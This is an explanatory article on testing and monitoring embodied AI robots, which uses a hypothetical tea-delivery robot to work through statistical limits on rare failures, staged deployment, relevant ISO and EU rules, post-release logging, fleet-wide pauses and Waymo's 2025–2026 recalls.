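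Suppose maintenance records show that the camera fails once in 1,000 deliveries. The team covers the camera at random moments in 300 test deliveries, with cold water in the mug and a dummy on the sofa. If the dummy stays dry every time, the chance that a camera failure leads to a burn is at most about 1%. The chance of a burn from this fault is then at most about 1 in 100,000 per delivery. The team would have needed 300,000 ordinary deliveries to support the same figure.

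The result depends on the maintenance records being accurate, and it covers only this one fault. The limits also add up, so twenty faults with a limit of 1 in 100,000 each would together allow a burn in 1 in 5,000 deliveries.

### Searching for rare combinations

Other accidents need an unlucky combination, such as a full mug, a turn and a dog that gets up at the wrong moment. In DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, the assurance company describes a way of finding such combinations in simulation and estimating how often they would occur:

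1. A statistical model learns from each test where safe conditions turn into unsafe ones, and picks the next test near that boundary.
2. The team draws part of its tests from the dangerous region and the rest from ordinary operation, in case the model has missed something.
3. It gives every result a weight, the probability of that situation in normal use divided by its probability in the tests.
4. It calculates an upper limit on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level.

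Suppose a dog lies close to the route in 1% of deliveries. The team simulates 1,000 deliveries, half of them ordinary and half with the dog placed near the route. About 505 of the runs include the dog and 495 don't. Each spill with the dog has a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02, and each spill without it has a weight of 2. If the robot spills in 20 of the runs with the dog and in none of the others, the estimated spill rate is 20 × 0.02/1,000, or about one in 2,500. Simulating 1,000 ordinary deliveries would probably have produced no spills.

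After 495 clean runs without the dog, the rule of three puts the upper limit for spills from other causes at 0.6% of those deliveries, 15 times the estimated rate. Lowering that limit takes little effort with more simulated runs but a lot with more real ones.

DNV tried the method on two simulated systems, a car following another and a drone holding its height, and obtained tighter limits than with ordinary random testing. DNV says the result holds only if the simulator resembles the real system closely enough and the team knows how often each situation occurs in normal use. If the team has to guess how often the dog lies near the route, the calculated limit is also a guess.

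### Testing the whole chain

A team may get good results when it tests its monitor, fallback and remote operators separately and still have a system that fails. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm in time in 90% of dangerous deliveries, the fallback then works in 95% of those cases, and the operator then finishes the job safely in 90% of the remaining ones. If all three have to work, the system prevents about 77% of the injuries (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90).

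Even that figure holds only if the parts fail independently. A covered camera can blind the monitor, prevent the fallback from finding a table and leave the operator with a black screen. Each part might have passed its own test with a working camera. Other faults occur only where one part hands over to the next. In the Cruise crash, for example, the taxi requested guidance from remote staff but moved off before they could reply.

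An end-to-end test of the tea robot could go like this:

1. Start an ordinary delivery with cold water in the mug and a dummy on the sofa.
2. Create the hazard itself, for instance by loosening the robot's grip. Sending the fallback an artificial alarm would skip the monitor.
3. Let the real monitor, fallback and operator on duty respond. The operator should know that tests happen, but not when.
4. Record the time of each handover and whether the dummy got wet.
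5. Repeat the test with a second problem, such as a slow connection or another robot already waiting for the operator.

If the dummy stays dry in 59 such tests, the team can say with 95% confidence that the chain fails in at most 5% of similar hazards. The team should report that figure for each hazard separately, since 59 successes in loose-grip tests are no evidence that the chain works when a toddler runs into the robot.

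### From a fenced cell to a shared space

This testing still leaves uncertainty, so a team should expose people to the robot gradually. Ando proposes collecting evidence in phases, including a pilot at one site, a transfer to another site and tests under degraded conditions. A simple version has three stages.

| Stage | Who is near the robot | Evidence needed before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced cell | Nobody while the robot can move | A hazard list, simulated trials and a measured worst-case stopping time |
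| Supervised site | Trained adults, with a supervisor at a stop control | Clean staged trials for each irreversible failure, fault injection and end-to-end tests |
| Shared space | People without training, possibly children | A review of every intervention at the supervised site, results from a second site and an independent check of the safety case |

The fence has to stand further away than the robot could fall or throw its load. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) gives the average height and weight of current humanoids as 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. It describes the safety rules for guarded cells as mature, so operating inside one is the easiest stage to justify. Agility's Digit still does its commercial work behind barriers.

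Moving the robot to a supervised site is riskier than it may seem from the test record. After 300 trials without a burn, the burn rate could still be 1%, which would mean about 30 burns in 3,000 deliveries. The team should keep some protection that doesn't depend on the robot, such as serving the drinks lukewarm.

Supervision also makes the record harder to interpret. If those 3,000 deliveries injure nobody, the result applies to the robot and the supervisor together. If the supervisor stepped in 12 times, the team should count all 12 as possible injuries until it has reviewed each case. The robot's own injury rate could then be as high as 0.65%, more than six times the limit that the clean record seems to support. Ando also warns about less visible help, such as an engineer who keeps restarting the robot or an operator who rewrites its instructions after a mistake. That help may not be available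 at the next site.

Testing the robot at the second site before the shared stage is important because the first site may have suited it unusually well. If the robot needs far more help at the second site than at the first, the team should go back to the supervised stage.

### Which standards apply

As of December 2026, ISO has published no safety standard specifically for robots that have to balance. Prather and Keller found that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without actively balancing.

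| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and their integration into workplaces | Current editions published in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots in personal and commercial use | 2014 edition in force and revision awaiting approval in June 2026 |
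| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI and safety functions | In draft, with a vote on part 3 closing in April 2026 |
| EU Regulation 2023/1230 | Machinery sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, according to the ISO proposal that led to a draft standard for balancing robots. The draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, would cover some of these risks, but it excludes household robots and the hazards of carrying dangerous loads such as acids. Drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a company in the working group, so publication is likely around mid-2028.

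The relevant standard for the tea robot is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers "mobile servant robots", among others. The revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, reached its final draft in July 2025 but was still unpublished in June 2026. A team should check which edition is in force before testing.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* will matter to any team that uses a neural network to detect people. Until its requirements are final, the main published guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024.

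### The EU's Machinery Regulation

Most standards are voluntary, but the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006, is law. It requires manufacturers to carry out a risk assessment that includes foreseeable misuse. Several of its requirements are directly relevant to irreversible failures. A lost connection must not create a hazard, and manufacturers must pay particular attention to preventing a machine from dropping what it holds, including after a power cut. An emergency stop may back up other safeguards but not replace them.

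The regulation has extra rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with varying levels of autonomy. They must stay within a defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct them. Their safety software must also record data about its decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an independent body to assess six categories of product, including safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after release, or also those whose parameters are fixed after training, which are far more common.

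Whether a fixed neural network counts as self-evolving could determine who checks a camera system that uses one to detect people. If it does, an outside body must assess the system. If it doesn't, the system probably falls into the ordinary category of devices for detecting people, and its manufacturer may assess it alone if the product follows a suitable harmonised standard.

The high-risk requirements of the European Union's AI Act, including human oversight under Article 14, were due to apply directly to some machinery. In July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI removed that direct application. The European Commission must now write the corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. It does not have to carry over the Article 26 duty to assign competent overseers.

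EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, are more critical of the two-year gap. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record the driver could use to find out why. The Machinery Regulation's recording rule may not help the driver much, because it reserves the data for showing national authorities that the machine complies.

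Few robots may meet the high-risk definition, because a robot must belong to one of the categories listed for outside assessment, according to a British government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). A humanoid would probably fall outside those categories if a learned policy moved its arms but conventional electronics handled every safety function. Its manufacturer could then release it without an outside assessment, even though the policy's mistakes could burn somebody. The quality of the manufacturer's own safety case therefore matters more.

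### Whether a learned component may carry a safety function

A *safety function* is a function that people's safety directly depends on, such as stopping a robot when somebody comes too close. Engineers disagree about whether a learned component should ever perform one. In *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026), Michael Bearman argues against it for warehouse robots and favours safety systems independent of the AI that steers the robot.

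NVIDIA, which sells computers and software for AI-based safety systems, argues that robots can't leave their cages without such systems. One of its examples is an automated forklift loading a trailer. The forklift's own sensors wrongly register the cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, so it crawls or stops. In NVIDIA's design, external cameras and a neural network check for people around the trailer. If the loading area is clear, a separate safety processor switches off the forklift's own protection. The protection comes back on if somebody walks in or a monitor detects that the images have become unreliable.

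The German testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected this safety concept, and Agility is building NVIDIA's platform into Digit's system for detecting people. But the monitor can't catch every error. It checks for problems such as a blocked camera or dim lighting, and the network could fail to detect a worker even in a clear image.

The main difficulty is the amount of evidence needed. A common target for industrial safety functions, performance level d, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years for one machine. For conventional safety systems, engineers can instead calculate hardware failure rates from the parts and check the software against a specification. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like to a camera,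 so a learned detector depends much more on testing.

Bearman's rule would also leave some of the hazards on a household robot's list uncovered, because it excludes AI and no conventional detector exists for them. A laser scanner, for example, can stop a robot for any object in its path, but it can't recognise a bucket of bleach or a sleeping dog under a blanket.

A workable compromise depends on what the learned component is allowed to do. Suppose a scanner misses one person in 100,000 and a neural network misses one in 1,000. If either can stop the robot, adding the network can't make the system miss more people than the scanner alone. But if the network can switch the scanner off, one person in 1,000 may be left unprotected, which is 100 times the scanner's rate. The Fraunhofer researchers avoided this problem by using their camera only to choose the protective zone.

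The scope of the draft ISO/IEC specification, as set out in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, includes both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. A team can therefore let a learned component add protection on fairly modest evidence, provided that the extra stops are themselves safe. Before letting the component switch off an existing protection, the team should have evidence as strong as it would demand for that protection.

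## Watching the robots after release

A team might release its tea robot after a few thousand test deliveries. If 1,000 of those robots each made ten deliveries a day, they would exceed that number on the first day. Even at the team's target rate of one burn per 100,000 deliveries, they would burn someone about every ten days. Watching the robots after release shows whether the real rate is higher and which failures the tests missed.

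### What to record

A good log lets somebody who wasn't there work out what the robot sensed, what its policy proposed and what the robot then did.

| Record | Use after an accident |
|---|---|
| Camera, joint and force readings, with times | Shows what the robot could have detected |
| Instruction, proposed actions and executed actions | Shows where a filter or fallback changed the movement |
| Monitor's scores, threshold and alarms | Shows whether an alarm came before the point of no return |
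| Human interventions, and what the person could see | Shows which good outcomes depended on a rescue |
| Versions of the model, software and settings | Identifies other robots that may have the same fault |

Four video streams at 5 megabits per second add up to about 216 gigabytes per robot per day, which is too much to upload from every home. The robot can instead keep overwriting its recordings and save only the minute before and after an alarm, a filter intervention, a hard contact or a rescue. It should also save a random sample of ordinary deliveries, because failures that the monitor misses won't appear in a log made up only of alarms.

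Suppose one robot spills tea beside a guest. The team could reconstruct the spill as follows.

1. Put all the records on one clock. If the camera's clock is 0.3 seconds slow, an alarm that came just before the spill will seem to have come after it.
2. Find the spill in the video and work back to the point of no return.
3. Compare the proposed actions with the executed ones. In this case, the policy proposed a steady turn and the safety filter suddenly halved the speed.
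4. Check when the monitor raised an alarm and what the fallback did.
5. Replay the sensor readings through the same software versions, changing one thing at a time.
6. Search the other robots' logs for the same pattern.

If the team had only the executed actions, it would probably conclude that the policy had braked too hard and retrain the wrong component. Replaying the recording works only until the point where the changed software would have moved the arm differently. After that, the recorded images no longer match what the robot would see, and the team has to continue in simulation or with cold water.

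### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have ended in an irreversible failure but didn't, such as a mug that slips but stays in the robot's hand. Suppose a mug slips once in 1,000 deliveries, and one slip in 100 ends in a burn. Ten robots that each make ten deliveries a day would then have a slip about every ten days but a burn only about once in three years. If the team recorded the slips, it would probably have time to improve the grip before anyone got hurt.

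On 22 September 2025, one of Waymo's driverless taxis slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, states that the company's own monitoring identified the event. The first citation for the same behaviour came three days later. Waymo did not decide to release a fix until 30 October, and by mid-November its cars had received 12 citations, though none had hit anyone.

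One known incident usually means there have been others. When NHTSA opened an investigation into a Waymo car that had passed a school bus's stop arm, it noted that the company's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar earlier incidents were likely.

### A thousand robots on the same day

Robots that run the same model share its weaknesses. For example, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads, its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. A single storm could put many of these cars in front of flooded lanes within an hour.

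The table compares two ways 1,000 robots could have the same average failure rate. In the first, each robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each day, independently of the others. In the second, all the robots meet the same unfamiliar condition on one day in 1,000 and fail.

| | Independent failures | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Failures on most days | 0 to 3 | 0 |
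| Ten or more failures on one day | About once in 9 million days | Once in 1,000 days, with 1,000 failures |
| Chance of a year without failures | Practically zero | 69% |

A first year without a failure would give the team 365,000 robot-days of data. If failures were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 in 120,000 per robot per day. But if the robots fail together, the team has only 365 independent observations, and the rate could be as high as 1 in 120.

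Real cases usually fall in between. When the clocks go back, for example, every robot in the country starts making its late-afternoon deliveries in the dark, and perhaps one in ten drops the mug.

### When to pause all of them

After the first failure, the team won't know whether the cause is local, such as a worn gripper, or common to all the robots. Pausing them is worthwhile if

c × n × f × M > cost of the pause

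where *c* is the probability that the cause is common, *n* the number of robots that would meet the condition before the team could investigate, *f* the chance that each of them would then cause the failure, and M the cost of one failure.

Suppose a robot burns somebody after dark on the day the clocks go back. Each of the 1,000 robots is due to make two deliveries after dark the next day. If darkness is the cause, each robot has a 10% chance of burning somebody, and a burn is as bad as 1,000 cancelled deliveries. Cancelling only the 2,000 deliveries after dark is worthwhile if the probability that darkness is the cause is above 2%. Cancelling all 10,000 of the day's deliveries is worthwhile only if that probability is above 10%.

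After one irreversible failure, the team should stop the affected kind of work on every robot with the same software, unless it has strong evidence that the cause was local. If it can't tell which kind of work is affected, it should stop all work. A second similar failure on the same day makes a common cause much more likely. If a fleet burns somebody every ten days on average, two burns in one day would happen by chance only about one day in 200.

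The team also needs a way to reach every robot quickly. Under California's 2026 rules for driverless vehicles, emergency officials can have a company direct its vehicles to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A pause command for a tea robot should start a tested fallback, such as putting the mug down, because cutting the power to 1,000 robots could cause many spills at once.

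### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's account of the spring events. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the autumn figures from a later filing.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on the 19th |
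| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving for the second time |
| 25 June | Waymo starts to resume freeway driving with new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane events |
| 9 November | Three more, in a construction closure on US 101 |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
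| By 17 November | Waymo pauses freeway driving nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles |

At least 15 of these 24 events happened on three days, as one would expect if the cars shared a fault. Waymo said that in May the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The June update addressed both problems and made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Cars were entering closed lanes again about three months after freeway driving resumed.

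California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The department also pointed to a car that had apparently tried to get around a police traffic break. Waymo is barred from freeway driving until it shows that it has corrected the problem.

The order covered only California, but the same fault could affect cars elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas and stopped in all five. Its cars kept driving on city streets. The rule above supports this kind of limited pause, but Waymo probably had grounds for it earlier, because by 6 November it had already had eight new events involving a fault it thought it had fixed.

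The first November recall concerns the closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no permanent fix by the end of the month, so it is keeping the cars off freeways. The second concerns police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car was obeying an officer's directions when something briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

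### Why the average can still be good

Waymo's cars have also been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Over 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023, or 82% fewer. There were 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

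The human figure includes a correction for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently analysed about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

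A repeated fault hardly affects such an average. If each of the 24 closed-lane events had added an injury crash, Waymo's total would have risen to 206, and the reduction would still have been 80%. The human figure also leaves out freeways, so the comparison provides little evidence about freeway driving.

The average hides other differences too. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes. In the Insurance Institute's study, Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers in only one city, Austin.

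The average is the right figure for judging whether the service as a whole reduces injuries. To judge whether the cars should use freeways, a regulator needs to know how often they enter the closed lanes they encounter and how dangerous each entry is. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 autumn events, but that record is compatible with a collision in as many as 24% of entries, and a single collision could kill a road worker.

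### What an update invalidates

A software update can fix one fault and introduce another. Waymo's school-bus problem first appeared in a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. An older feature made the cars move on if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. With the new predictions, the software sometimes concluded that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, so the car drove on. Testing the new predictions alone might not have revealed the fault, which came from their interaction with the older feature.

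| Change | What it invalidates | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | Alarm thresholds, lead times and measured failure rates | Calibration on new successful rollouts, staged failures and end-to-end tests |
| New monitor or filter | Detection and false-alarm rates | Replays of old recordings, then live tests |
| Slower computation | The time budget and every margin based on it | Worst-case timing |
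| New gripper or brakes | Stopping distances and fallback tests | Braking and load tests, then the tests for a new policy |

A new policy needs a new conformal calibration even if the robot behaves much as before. A larger model that takes just 0.1 seconds longer to respond would increase the separation distance in the earlier example from 1.09 to 1.35 metres. Tests of a separate safety controller remain valid if an update changes neither the controller nor the way the robot moves and stops.

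The team can then release the update to a few robots before the rest. Suppose the update causes one burn in 10,000 deliveries, and ten robots make 700 deliveries in a week. The chance of seeing a burn that week is only about 7%, but if there are 100 near misses for every burn, the team should see about seven near misses. The team should also keep the previous version ready so that it can at least undo the update.

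A fix needs the same scrutiny as any other update. Waymo finished installing its fix for school bus violations in November 2025, but most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after that, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA is now examining whether the fix was adequate.

### What companies have to report

US rules require much more detail about driverless vehicles than about other robots. NHTSA, the road-safety agency, collects reports of their crashes under a standing order from 2021. Workplace accidents involving other robots fall under the rules of OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, and household robots fall under the Consumer Product Safety Act.

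| | Driverless vehicles | Industrial robots | Home robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The vehicle's maker or operator | The employer | The maker, importer, distributor or retailer |
| What triggers a report | A crash, even one with minor damage | A death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | Information suggesting a dangerous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury |
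| Deadline | Five days or monthly, depending on the crash | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the others | 24 hours after obtaining the information |
| Near misses | Not covered | Not covered | Only if they point to a reportable defect |

The vehicle reports include many minor crashes. In 41% of the collisions in Waymo's analysis of impact speeds, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. One report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) gives the road type, weather and driving software version for a crash that injured nobody.

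An OSHA report has no standard field for the version of a robot's software. If the same faulty policy injured workers at ten factories, the agency could receive ten reports from ten employers with nothing to connect them. An injury that needed stitches but no hospital admission would not trigger an immediate report. With home robots, the company may never hear about a burn that the family treats itself. None of these rules requires companies to publish how many hours their robots work, so outsiders often can't calculate an injury rate.

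Even the vehicle rules leave out important events that are not crashes, such as entering a closed lane without hitting anything. They also leave out blocking an ambulance, as a Waymo car did for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026).

A company that sells tea robots could fill most of these gaps itself. It could publish the number of deliveries, burns, near misses and human rescues for each software version, and require its business customers to report these events within a day. A hospital buying 20 of the robots could require those figures in its contract.
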